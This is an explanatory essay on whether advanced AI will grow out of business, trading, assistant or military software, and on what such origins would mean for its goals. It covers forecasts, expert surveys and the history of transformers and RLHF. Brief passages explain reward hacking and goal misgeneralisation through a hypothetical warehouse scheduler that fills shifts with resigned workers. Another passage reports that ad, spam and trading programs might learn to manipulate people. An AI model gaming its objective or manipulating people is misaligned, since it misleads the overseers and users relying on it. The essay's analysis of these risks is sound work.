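# Whether advanced AI will grow out of business, driving or military software, and what that origin would mean for its goals

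## What does it mean for an AI to come from a particular kind of software?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, across fields. For decades people have guessed that it would develop from ordinary software built to manage firms, drive cars, trade shares, answer requests or fight wars. Many of them also expected the resulting AI to keep the aims its makers had built in and the view of the world it had learned from its original task.

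Suppose a program schedules shifts for a warehouse. In its first year, it only matches people to hours. The vendor then adds a forecast of orders, because staffing depends on how much there is to pack, and later adds hiring, purchasing and pricing, because each of those changes the forecast. After fifteen years of additions, the program runs the firm, and the managers mostly approve what it proposes. Its actions might still reliably push toward cheap, fully covered shifts, but on a larger scale, and it might represent people mainly as hours, wages and absences. Or so little of the original program might survive that its start in shift planning would hardly matter.

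Choosing between those answers depends on what "comes from" means, and that takes some vocabulary.

### How developers build a modern AI system

Narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. General-purpose AI performs many kinds of task, from summarising text to writing computer code. Both definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with more than 100 expert contributors. "General-purpose" is a weaker term than AGI because a general-purpose system may still do many of its tasks worse than people.

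Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units. Numbers called weights (or parameters) set the strength of each connection. Training, rather than programmers, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Language models belong to a wider category called foundation models, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines as models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

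*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes counting training data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. Large collections of web text would qualify, but weather records would not. A model that only generates music would not meet the other half of the definition, which concerns the range of uses. The same paper finds none of the available definitions fully satisfying. This matters for the warehouse program because a product that grows by small additions could go from narrow to general without anyone being able to say in which year it did.

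Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens of thousands of chips or more. A language model predicts text during this stage, and learns a good deal about the world because the text describes it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Bengio and colleagues describe a general model that is trained further on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an answer or an action, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer or come from an automatic check, such as whether code works.

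The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, while the goal is what the trained system actually steers toward. The two can differ, so nobody can simply read a system's goal off its objective. Suppose the warehouse program is scored on keeping labour costs low while covering every shift. If the scoring script only checks that each slot holds a name, the program could score well by filling slots with people who have resigned. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Or suppose every good rota in the training records also had few late changes. The program might then learn to avoid late changes, which would look exactly like learning to cover shifts until a week of flu left gaps and the program didn't fill them. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that fits its training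 but departs from the intended one in new situations.

### Four senses of origin

When someone describes an AI as coming out of scheduling software, they may mean that it inherits code and methods. Methods are easy to reuse and bring little else from the original system. The transformer, the network design behind most leading general-purpose models, greatly improved translation, image recognition and speech recognition, and it would be odd to infer from the shared design that a speech recogniser has a translator's purposes. Trained weights, however, store what a model has learned, so a system that starts from another system's weights also starts with that system's knowledge and habits.

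They may instead mean the data and tasks the system learned from. The warehouse program has processed clock-in times, sick notes and order volumes, and origin in this sense bears most directly on what it would know. A system can also inherit traits from another through data, without sharing any code. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student may pick up much of how the teacher works through a problem without sharing any of its weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system.

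The training objective is another candidate, such as profit for a trading program or distance driven without a fault for a driving program. Most people seem to have this objective in mind when they worry about an AI's aims.

Finally, an AI's origin can mean the buyer and market the product serves. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes a supply chain that runs from data, hardware, energy, labour and code, through the model, to products in many sectors and countries. In this account, the buyer is at the opposite end of the chain from the data, and a single model can serve buyers with little in common.

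The warehouse program's code, records, objective and customers all belong to warehousing, so it has the same origin in all four senses. This is probably why it feels natural to speak of origin as one thing. But a product the US military has just started using has different origins depending on which sense is meant.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 31 August 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, added ChatGPT to its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil. In a press release quoted by Fortune (2026), the department promised "a familiar commercial experience" that is "tailored to warfighter needs". If software is classified by the market it serves, ChatGPT Mil is military software. It has 3 million potential users, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues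 With OpenAI Partnership*.

The system is less military in the other senses. Its methods come from a consumer chat product. The training sets behind leading models hold an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's summary of the training content for its GPT-6 Astra model also mentions partnerships that may give the company access to non-public archives. But most of what such models learn from presumably has nothing to do with war. The usual training objectives are predicting text, pleasing human raters and passing automatic checks. Even the tasks are mild so far. Vincent lists document-heavy, unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. Whether this is "an AI developed for the military" therefore depends on which sense is meant.

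A buyer can still influence how the developer makes the model. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the clause was a draft proposal, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether or not the clause was in the signed contract, the request clearly shows a customer trying to change how a model behaves. Meeting it would quite possibly have required further training, and market demand would then have started to alter the objective.

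By choosing among sellers, a buyer can also lead the market to favour some AI behaviours over others without anyone retraining a model. Vincent recounts that the Pentagon had planned to offer Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, on the same platform. The plan collapsed because Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access for any purpose it considered lawful. A federal judge has since ruled the Pentagon's later measures against Anthropic illegal.

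### Growing into generality, or starting there

The warehouse program gradually becomes general through many narrow additions. Tomasik (2014) gives the reasoning behind this picture in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He thinks machines differ in their degree of generality, with no sharp line between AI and AGI, and he expects progress to come mostly through small tweaks. One of his examples is the Atari-playing program that DeepMind described in 2015. It could learn many games, which made it more general than most game programs, but it scored 0% on *Montezuma's Revenge* until researchers added a form of "curiosity" that encouraged it to explore.

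In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler describes general capability as a growing collection of AI services rather than a single program. One of those services is developing new services. *Book Review* (2019), a post about Drexler's argument on the blog Slate Star Codex, offered evidence from the time: Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were two different AIs, and there was no reason to write one that did both jobs.

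AlphaGo is also the best counterexample to accretion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Tomasik quotes at length, pointed out that DeepMind had not adopted much of the detailed tuning in the best open-source Go programs or, as far as he knew, worked with any of the companies selling Go software. It reused one widely known search method but mostly started afresh, and its new design overtook programs that had been improved for years. Tomasik grants the point for Go but attributes it to the simplicity of the game. He argues that real-world problems need masses of untidy data and specialised services that no newcomer can reproduce alone, and his usual example is Google's search engine.

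The alternative to accretion is to build a general system from the start and then sell it for narrow uses. Foundation models work this way. Bengio and colleagues describe one company designing a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's general-purpose model. The chatbot looks like an older kind of narrow product, but it descends from a general system, the reverse of the warehouse program's history. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that every adapted model inherits the defects of the foundation model beneath it. Pretraining is therefore the first place to look for what a customer-service bot has inherited, before its customer-service role.

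One model now handles many of the jobs that the 2019 review expected separate AIs to do. The idea of assembled services has held up better. Bengio and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Developers still add parts over time, but they add them to a model that was already general before it had customers.

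A single product can also combine the two routes. Suppose that in year twelve the warehouse vendor replaces its own planning engine with a licensed foundation model. The brand, the customers and the stream of shift records all continue, and the sales history still goes back to the first rota, but the model's weights do not come from any of the vendor's earlier software. Whether the new system "grew out of" scheduling software then depends on which sense of origin one means, and the brand is surely the least informative for predicting the system's behaviour.

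### Two claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about the origin of AGI usually combine two claims. The path claim is that AGI will come from one particular line of software, such as business, driving or defence software. The inheritance claim is that the line an AGI comes from determines its goals and its understanding of the world.

In an undated online discussion, *AI origin question*, people argue about both at once. The opening post lists possible ancestors, from a better Siri to programs that write advertisements, trade shares or search data for threats to national security. One reply disputes the path claim, arguing that anyone who knew enough to make such a program generally intelligent by mistake would know enough to do it on purpose, so deliberate construction is the likelier route. The first poster makes a good point in response, asking how people would get that knowledge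 and whether nobody would have used it to make a great deal of money along the way.

Other comments address what the AI would be like. The first poster observes that programs for advertising, spam or trading would have formally specified goals which, in the long term, they could satisfy without any human beings. Someone else expects an AI descended from Siri to be friendly, because the marketplace selects friendly agents. Another commenter replies that it selects friendly-*looking* ones, much as it has sold people mortgages they could not repay. The worry about trading programs and the hope about Siri could both be correct about the same system, since its training objective could pull it away from friendliness while customers filtered out whatever unfriendly behavior they happened to notice.

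Tomasik comes closer than most writers to claiming that an AI would inherit its goals from its origins. He writes that commercial and military objectives are "themselves moral values of a certain kind", and that an AI socialised somewhat as children are might keep the values of the people who brought it up. In one of his imagined timelines, military AIs keep some of the militarism of their training long after their war is over. In another, digital assistants that learned by inferring their owners' wishes end up running most of the world and mostly protect those owners. However, he expects most of the military timeline to be wrong, and he doubts that socialising would work at all if an AI improved itself too fast for its makers to correct mistakes.

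Either claim can be true without the other. AGI might develop from business software but be retrained so much along the way that nothing of the original objective remained. Or it might come from a laboratory that set out to build AGI with no product in mind. The path claim would then be false for business, driving and military software, but the inheritance claim would still hold, because the system would be shaped by text prediction and by whatever its raters rewarded.

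The inheritance claim covers both goals and understanding, and an AI can inherit one without the other. If the warehouse vendor retrained its program on the whole public internet but kept scoring it on labour costs, the program would learn a great deal about people beyond their hours and absences, but training would still push its goals in the same direction as in the first year.

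## Which kinds of software did people expect general AI to grow from?

In the 2010s, the AI that most people used ranked search results, caught spam or recommended films, and guesses about the origin of AGI usually started from products like these. *AI origin question*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, opens with one of the longer lists of guesses. The thread is undated, but it mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which took that name in 2013. The poster asked how AGI might plausibly arise if no capable people were working on AI safety, and proposed eight answers: an improved Siri, a program that writes text advertisements for Google, a similar program for spam, a program that trades shares or otherwise maximises profit, a program that makes viral music videos from scratch, an artificial programmer, a program that searches huge amounts of data for national security threats,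 and uploads (computer copies of human brains).

The science writer Annalee Newitz gave another list in Gizmodo's *The Unexpected Places Where Artificial Intelligence Will Emerge*, with seven candidates: war machines, Google's search engine, the recommendation engines of Netflix and Amazon, spam filters, the surveillance system of the US National Security Agency (NSA), robotic space explorers and financial trading systems. The article is also undated, but it describes the Curiosity rover, which landed in August 2012, as already driving around Mars. The forum poster had also listed spam software, but imagined a program that sends spam rather than one that catches it.

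Much of Newitz's support comes from fiction. The spam filter is from Charles Stross's novel *Rule 34*, and the surveillance system is from the television series *Person of Interest*. Newitz also writes about machines becoming "self-aware", which is different from being able to do most intellectual work.

Scaruffi (2018) concluded in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that AGI was more likely to descend from a military machine or an advertising algorithm than from "humanitarian software". He based this on who funded AI research. Military agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had traditionally paid for most of it, and companies that depend on advertising revenue were now investing heavily as well.

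*How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, an essay by the science fiction author David Brin written in 2017 or later, sorts the approaches to AI into six groups. In the approach he calls "emergentist", simple components combine to solve a specific problem, and general ability appears in a system that nobody intended as an AGI. He thought this was most likely to happen in high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

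### Why trading software was a favourite

Trading is a candidate for the forum poster, for Newitz and for Brin, but they had different programs in mind.

The most careful argument for trading software came from a commenter in *AI origin question*, who asked which program has the greatest incentive to be general. The stock market contains many kinds of companies, so a trading program gains from understanding many fields. For example, it has to judge whether the projects of a company that claims to make nanotechnology are realistic or "nice-sounding nonsense". A program that writes advertisements or spam only has to produce a short, interesting story about nanotechnology, which is a matter of human psychology. The commenter thought the artificial programmer and the security program were too narrow by comparison, but added that having an incentive to be general does not mean the problem has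 been solved.

I think the best criterion offered in these discussions is whether doing the job better keeps requiring knowledge of more fields. A shift-planning program runs out of useful things to learn fairly early, since knowing chemistry won't help it write a better rota. For a program that picks shares, there is no obvious point at which learning about more fields stops being useful. But it can also make money without learning about nanotechnology, by buying an analyst's report or finding patterns in prices.

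High-frequency trading fits the commenter's argument poorly, because a program that holds a share for a fraction of a second has little use for knowing whether a company's plans are sound. Newitz chose trading systems for their speed and strangeness, citing the "flash crash" of 2010, when huge numbers of very fast transactions caused a sudden fall in share prices. The crash is evidence that many simple programs can together do something nobody planned, as drivers do in a traffic jam, but it isn't evidence of broad ability.

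Brin's reasons were money and secrecy. He claimed that Wall Street firms had put more into this kind of AI research than all the top universities combined, and that they worked without scientific criticism or peer review. He also considered the programs' built-in ethos "predatory" and "insatiable". Defence systems worried him less, because "generals and admirals love off-switches". Brin and Scaruffi both considered funding but disagreed about the military.

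Funding can be a poor guide because the resulting software may have little to do with the funder's business. Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay, written mostly in 2014, notes that DARPA funds academic AI work. A university group with a military grant might produce a general learning method whose only military connection is its funding.

Tomasik looked at methods instead, and thought reinforcement learning came closest to what AGI needs because it chooses actions, whereas most machine learning only supplies information, such as what object a picture contains. It was also one of the least used methods in commerce, and most of its uses were in robotics and video games. He therefore expected "many decades" to pass before Google built even a mammal-level AGI. He thought research with such a distant payoff suited universities or governments better, although he acknowledged that Google was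 not a normal company. If he was right about the methods, most commercial spending on AI at the time was not going toward general AI.

### Data, contact with people, and a body

Google's search engine is a candidate because of its data. Newitz suggests that an AI may need billions of examples of social interaction, and Google's servers record what people find relevant and which things they group together. Tomasik similarly says that, in his experience, learning algorithms matter less than the data behind them, and Google has so many users that even obscure searches and spelling mistakes appear in its logs. The NSA's system would have both a large amount of data and an unusual range of it, since it combines social networks, financial transactions, surveillance cameras and voice communications. Range is probably more important than amount, because a search log can contain a billion clicks without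 showing why people clicked.

Other kinds of software were candidates because they deal with people. Newitz compares a recommendation engine to an infant, who becomes a person partly by working out what the people nearby want. The case for spam filters is stronger than this analogy. A filter has to read, and senders keep changing their wording to get past it, so the task is never finished. The same is true of share trading when programs trade against each other.

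*AI origin question* drew a darker conclusion from software's contact with people. Programs that write advertisements, send spam, trade shares or make viral videos all have some need to manipulate people in the short term. Their makers would see nothing suspicious in a program that learned this dangerous skill, because manipulation would be its job. Commenters disagreed about whether customers would reject such programs, but the point about suspicion holds either way.

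The remaining criterion, having a body, favours robots. Newitz cites the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, who believes that human-like intelligence depends on the relationship between brain and body. If so, AI is most likely to come from machines that learn from their surroundings by moving through them, including military robots. Space robots also have to be capable enough to make many decisions alone, because mission control is roughly 20 minutes away from Curiosity by radio, and the delay for a robot on Jupiter's moon Europa might be an hour or more. The journalist Richard Rhodes suggested at a conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence that AI might emerge in space robots.

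Brin argues that AI might need a body and something like a childhood. Human beings are helpless for far longer than other mammals of their size, and he thinks only what children learn by batting at things, crawling, walking and falling over could justify this. He imagines developers putting AI into small, child-like bodies and placing them in human homes. He expects this to happen for commercial reasons anyway, as families buy robotic toys, then nannies, then playmates. He admits that this approach would be slow and calls it the least studied of his six, but also the only one that has demonstrably led to intelligence, many billions of times.

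The criteria favour different kinds of software. A Mars rover has a body but almost no contact with people, while an advertising algorithm has money, data and an audience but no body. The arguments based on bodies and contact with people generalise from human intelligence, the only known case of general intelligence. The arguments based on money and data rest on how ordinary technologies develop, so they draw on more cases, but ones less similar to general AI.

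### Could it happen by mistake?

The main objection in *AI origin question* is that anyone able to make such a program general by mistake could do it on purpose. This applies to every candidate on the list except uploads. The two sides then disagreed about who would do it on purpose. The objector expected most of the work to come from ordinary research rather than a search for immediate gain, with universities, a government arms race or something in between completing it. The original poster replied that the people trying to build AGI at the time "seem like kooks" and had little support from respectable institutions. The poster thought a government would be more likely to pay for weapons or surveillance than for general intelligence as such.

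The poster was right that few people were trying to build general AI directly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes those who were as "a small minority" in a field that concentrated on specific scientific and engineering problems. Within that minority, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, distinguish human-level AI from the narrow software already running trading systems, video games, "battlebots" and fraud detection.

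Tomasik doubted that AGI could arrive unnoticed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that people might overlook a system's progress until it passed some threshold, but Tomasik found this absurd, at least for the developers, who "would live and breathe performance numbers". He added that companies turn research into a product as soon as it offers even a modest gain, because that may be enough to win customers. Companies would therefore be selling partly general systems, and deliberately improving them, well before anyone had a fully general one.

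I find this convincing against the idea that a spam filter could suddenly become a general AI, but less so against the forum poster's list. An advertising company trying to raise its click rate might first find, by accident, a training method that works for many other tasks, and then develop it deliberately. The resulting AGI would still have begun in advertising, with that company's data, staff and first customers.

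Uploads are a separate case because the copied brain is already general. The commenter who favoured trading thought that whether uploads or designed programs came first would depend on what people learned first. If people understood intelligence well enough to define it formally, they could write it as code. If they had enormously powerful hardware and knew which parts of the brain mattered, uploads might come first, though a designed AGI could still overtake them later.

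### Growth with no single ancestor

Tomasik returned to the subject in an undated essay on his website Reducing Suffering that discusses a language model from 2019. He expects AGI to extend present trends in computing, with automation spreading through all parts of life. Some systems would do specific tasks, such as truck driving or psychotherapy, and others would control other automated systems. Computers already work this way, since operating systems and firewalls coordinate or monitor programs such as office software and music players. If he is right, it makes little sense to look for a single program that will become AGI.

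He supports this with some arithmetic about the economy. Let the world economy be the sum of 100 equally important components. In one year, a single component grows by 10,000%, which makes it 101 times as large, and the other 99 grow by 2%. The economy as a whole then grows by a factor of

0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 2.

A huge increase in one component has only doubled the total. Tomasik expects something similar for intelligence, which he thinks comes from many parts interacting in complex ways. For example, a huge advance in spam filtering would not improve a system's ability to plan a journey.

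Tomasik's example is a revolution by ordinary standards, despite his word "merely", because an economy growing at 2% a year takes about 35 years to double. His sum also treats the components as independent. If the breakthrough helped each of the other 99 components to double, the total would triple within the year, and a breakthrough in writing software could plausibly have that kind of effect. The sum might also overstate the gain. In his earlier essay, Tomasik quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, the total is no longer the sum of the parts, and a hundredfold gain in one of them might achieve almost nothing.

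The disagreement depends on whether intelligence is more like an economy or an invention. Tomasik accepts that aircraft improved abruptly, but he thinks this happened because artificial flight, like nuclear weapons, rests on insights into relatively simple physical principles. If general intelligence also rests on a few simple principles, his analogy between intelligence and an economy fails. He says that neither side has a conclusive argument.

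The 2019 language model is OpenAI's GPT-2, which he offers as one more small step. It could do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarising without being trained specifically for any of these tasks, but it was narrow in most other ways. This fits his view that generality comes in degrees. It fits less well with the idea that software becomes general as abilities are added one at a time, because nobody had added those four abilities to GPT-2 separately.

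Tomasik also borrows an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the city square. On this view, listing programs that might turn into AGI is like listing blacksmiths who might forge an industry.

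### A personal assistant that learns its owner

Even so, Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay sketches a route that starts from personal digital assistants. He wrote this timeline partly as an alternative to a military one, which he conceded left out the possibly dominant effects of economically driven AI.

The story begins in 2014, with technology companies using narrow AI for voice recognition, web search, recommendations and assistants. By 2024, deep learning is widespread, and a search engine can infer the mood, personality and situation of the person typing. By 2035, assistants predict their users' wishes so accurately that people let them do some mundane tasks without supervision. In 2065, they can do most of a human personal assistant's work. By 2095, they are essentially full copies of their owners, and some people have dozens, with more assistants to supervise them. A few assistants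 make disastrous mistakes. The courts hold owners responsible and people become more cautious, but competitive pressure keeps them handing over work. By 2110, the world moves too fast for biological humans to take part, and in 2130 countries led by assistants set up a world government to prevent costly wars.

In this story, the assistant becomes general by trying to predict what a person wants. Predicting what a lawyer wants from a contract requires some knowledge of contracts, and predicting what a nurse wants requires some knowledge of wards and medicines. A company that sells one assistant to everybody therefore has a reason to make it cover almost every kind of work. That incentive looks at least as strong as the one behind the trading program, though the commenter who compared the candidates did not consider it.

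In Tomasik's timeline, assistants become better at knowing what people want and better at doing it at the same time. This is the weak step, because he gives no separate reason why they would become able to do it. A good secretary may know exactly which theorem a mathematician hopes to prove and have no idea how to prove it. Tomasik also left open whether the assistants would misread their owners in ways that nobody could reverse, and whether some people would build assistants with drives of their own.

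The scenario's order of events is more useful than its dates, which deserve little weight by Tomasik's own account. He reports that his estimates for ordinary programming tasks are often wrong by a factor of 2 and sometimes by 4 or even 10, and he recommends similar modesty about AGI.

### Services that build other services

Drexler's view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is close to Tomasik's, and Tomasik noted the similarity, although he had read only two summaries of Drexler's work. Unlike Tomasik, Drexler gives a special role to software that automates AI research and development. Each research task that developers automate makes it quicker to build the next AI tool, including tools that automate more of the research. Carried far enough, this process yields what he calls comprehensive AI services, a collection of services that can add any service it lacks.

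Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities. The development process as a whole has this ability, and no single product needs it. A translation service can be superhuman at translating and do nothing else. Agents that pursue goals are one class of product among many, and he argues that a general-purpose agent would offer no compelling value over the services. Systems that rewrite themselves might still appear, but probably in a world that already had superintelligent services of every kind.

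Of the eight candidates in *AI origin question*, the artificial programmer is closest to Drexler's engine of progress. The commenter who favoured trading software dismissed the artificial programmer as too narrow, based on what the program itself has to understand. An artificial programmer may know nothing about nanotechnology, but this narrowness hardly matters if it can write a program that evaluates nanotechnology companies.

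Drexler's discussion of translation also complicates the argument from incentives. He points out that translation systems learn from open-ended collections of text, and that wide knowledge of the world can improve their work. A translation system can therefore benefit from knowledge of any subject without needing to do anything except translate. The case for share trading had not distinguished between breadth of knowledge and breadth of action.

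He also answers Brin's worry about slow childhoods. Self-driving vehicles can pool their experience, so the whole fleet can use what a system learns from one car. If AI does need to learn by moving through the world, each machine wouldn't have to start from scratch, as each human child does.

Drexler says his model is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Developers could follow it because it is safer or more practical, or they could ignore it. He acknowledges that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

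### What the experts were asked

Two surveys from this period come near the question of origins, though neither asked which product would turn into AGI.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed specialists at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, DC. According to Müller and Bostrom, the sample was 21 people, who answered on paper and not anonymously. The respondents gave a 50% chance of AI passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

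AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that participants also estimated the probability of a negative social impact if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military, or a profit-focused private company. They reached no consensus. Because the question specified the developer, the answers bear on whether origin matters but not on which origin is more likely. Even with a larger sample, they would be hard to interpret, because someone who feared a military AGI might have been thinking of its goals, the secrecy around it, or what generals would order it to do.

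Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, with 170 replies from 549 people. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked which research approaches might contribute most to its development. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list and ticked nearly five each on average. These are some of the results:

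| Research approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI with a body) | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (uploads) | 29.0% |
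| Robotics | 4.1% |

Most of these methods and resources could serve a bank, a carmaker or an army equally well. The answers on embodied systems and robotics come closest to testing the popular guesses. About a third of respondents thought embodied systems would contribute, but only 4.1% chose robotics, which counts against the idea that AGI would come out of robot-building. Neural networks, hardware and datasets, the combination behind today's leading systems, each got less than 40%.

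There are good reasons not to rely on the figures. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and they write that the particular options "are not of much significance". Some answers also conflict. About 30 people (17.8%) chose the option that no method will ever contribute, yet only 7 said that the chance of such a system would never reach 50%.

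The sample is another problem. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, meaning people from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI and so already took the idea seriously. The groups gave similar answers on most approaches. The exception was whole brain emulation, the uploading route from the forum's list, which 46% of the AGI conference group and none of the most cited authors chose.

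## Where did today's most general systems come from?

ChatGPT, Claude and the other leading general-purpose systems descend from programs trained to predict the next word of a text. None of the lists from the 2010s included such software, although people already had a simple version on their phone keyboards. The systems' network design came from research on translation, and most of their knowledge came from predicting text. Developers later trained them to please users and complete tasks.

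### From a translator to a text predictor

The standard networks for language once processed a sentence one word at a time. This made training slow, because each step had to wait for the one before it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a training sentence at once and connects each word directly to every other. Nearly all of the eight researchers worked at Google.

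For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then combines them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

QKᵀ is a table of scores for how well each word's query matches each word's key. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns each row into weights that add up to one, and the output for each word is a weighted average of the values. In "the lorry couldn't pass under the bridge because it was too tall", the network can learn to give "lorry" a large weight when processing "it".

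Nothing in the formula refers to translation or even to language, but the transformer was first tested on language tasks. On a public English-to-German translation test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Several copies of Google's earlier translation system working together had scored 26.3. The transformer also did well at parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

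The translator had an encoder, which processed the original sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation piece by piece, predicting each piece from the original and the pieces before it. Without the original sentence, a decoder simply continues a text. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, was a transformer decoder with 12 layers, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). It used the decoder's design and predicted one piece at a time, but it did not use the translator's weights or its collection of translated sentences.

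OpenAI then made the models much larger. The first GPT had about 100 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The training text grew from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's training as much like GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up", so GPT-3's main inheritance from GPT-2 was its training method.

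When Brown and colleagues developed GPT-3, getting good results on a new language task usually meant fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples of that task, sometimes hundreds of thousands. They wanted to remove this practical obstacle, so they described each task to GPT-3 in words, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, and didn't change its weights. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. It could also translate and do three-digit arithmetic. It still did poorly on some tests, including one of judging whether one statement follows from another, and a few of its scores may have been too high because test questions had appeared in its training text.

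Text prediction probably meets the criterion from the trading debate better than trading does, because predicting text more accurately keeps requiring knowledge of more fields. Knowledge of chemistry helps a model predict the next line of a chemistry paper, and knowledge of contract law helps with a contract. But no large group of customers was asking for a program that could continue any text, so market demand did little to drive this stage of AI's development.

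### Training on human approval

A plain text predictor continues a text rather than doing what someone asks, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as a list on a web page would. The method used to fix this came from work on games and robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of short clips of systems playing Atari games or moving simulated robots. The systems learned from these choices, without access to the game's score. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

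Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used 40 contractors to help train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked the models' different answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers that the reward model scored highly.

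OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI later used the same approach for ChatGPT.

InstructGPT started from GPT-3's weights, so it inherited much of what GPT-3 had learned as well as its design. For example, it could follow some instructions about computer code, although such instructions were very rare in the fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the model worse at some standard language tests, and they reduced this loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Fine-tuning also added a new training objective, based on the preferences of what they call "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

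### Training on code that works

Human ratings are slow to collect, and a rater may prefer an answer that merely looks right. A computer can check a program by running it. Developers now give a model a programming task, let it write and run code, and reward it when the code passes the tests. They use similar training for other work on a computer, such as finding information in files or filling in web forms. The model starts this stage with weights already shaped by text prediction and human approval, and the new objective is to pass a check.

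Programming has since become one of the main uses of general models, including inside the laboratories that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. In January, Fortune (2026) had collected other figures, which count quite different things:

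| Code counted | Share written by AI | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code | 100% | Cherny |
| All code at Anthropic, January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Anthropic spokesperson |
| Code merged at Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code's own code | About 90% | Anthropic |
| Code at Microsoft, April 2025 | About 30% | Microsoft's chief executive |
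| Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub, United States | About 29% | A study in *Science* |

One engineer's output, a company's merged code and a sample of public functions are not comparable, so the table can't show how far Anthropic is ahead of Microsoft. Only the last row comes from researchers outside the companies, and the other figures come from firms with something to sell. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June account while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, though the company was also calling for an industry-wide pause in AI development.

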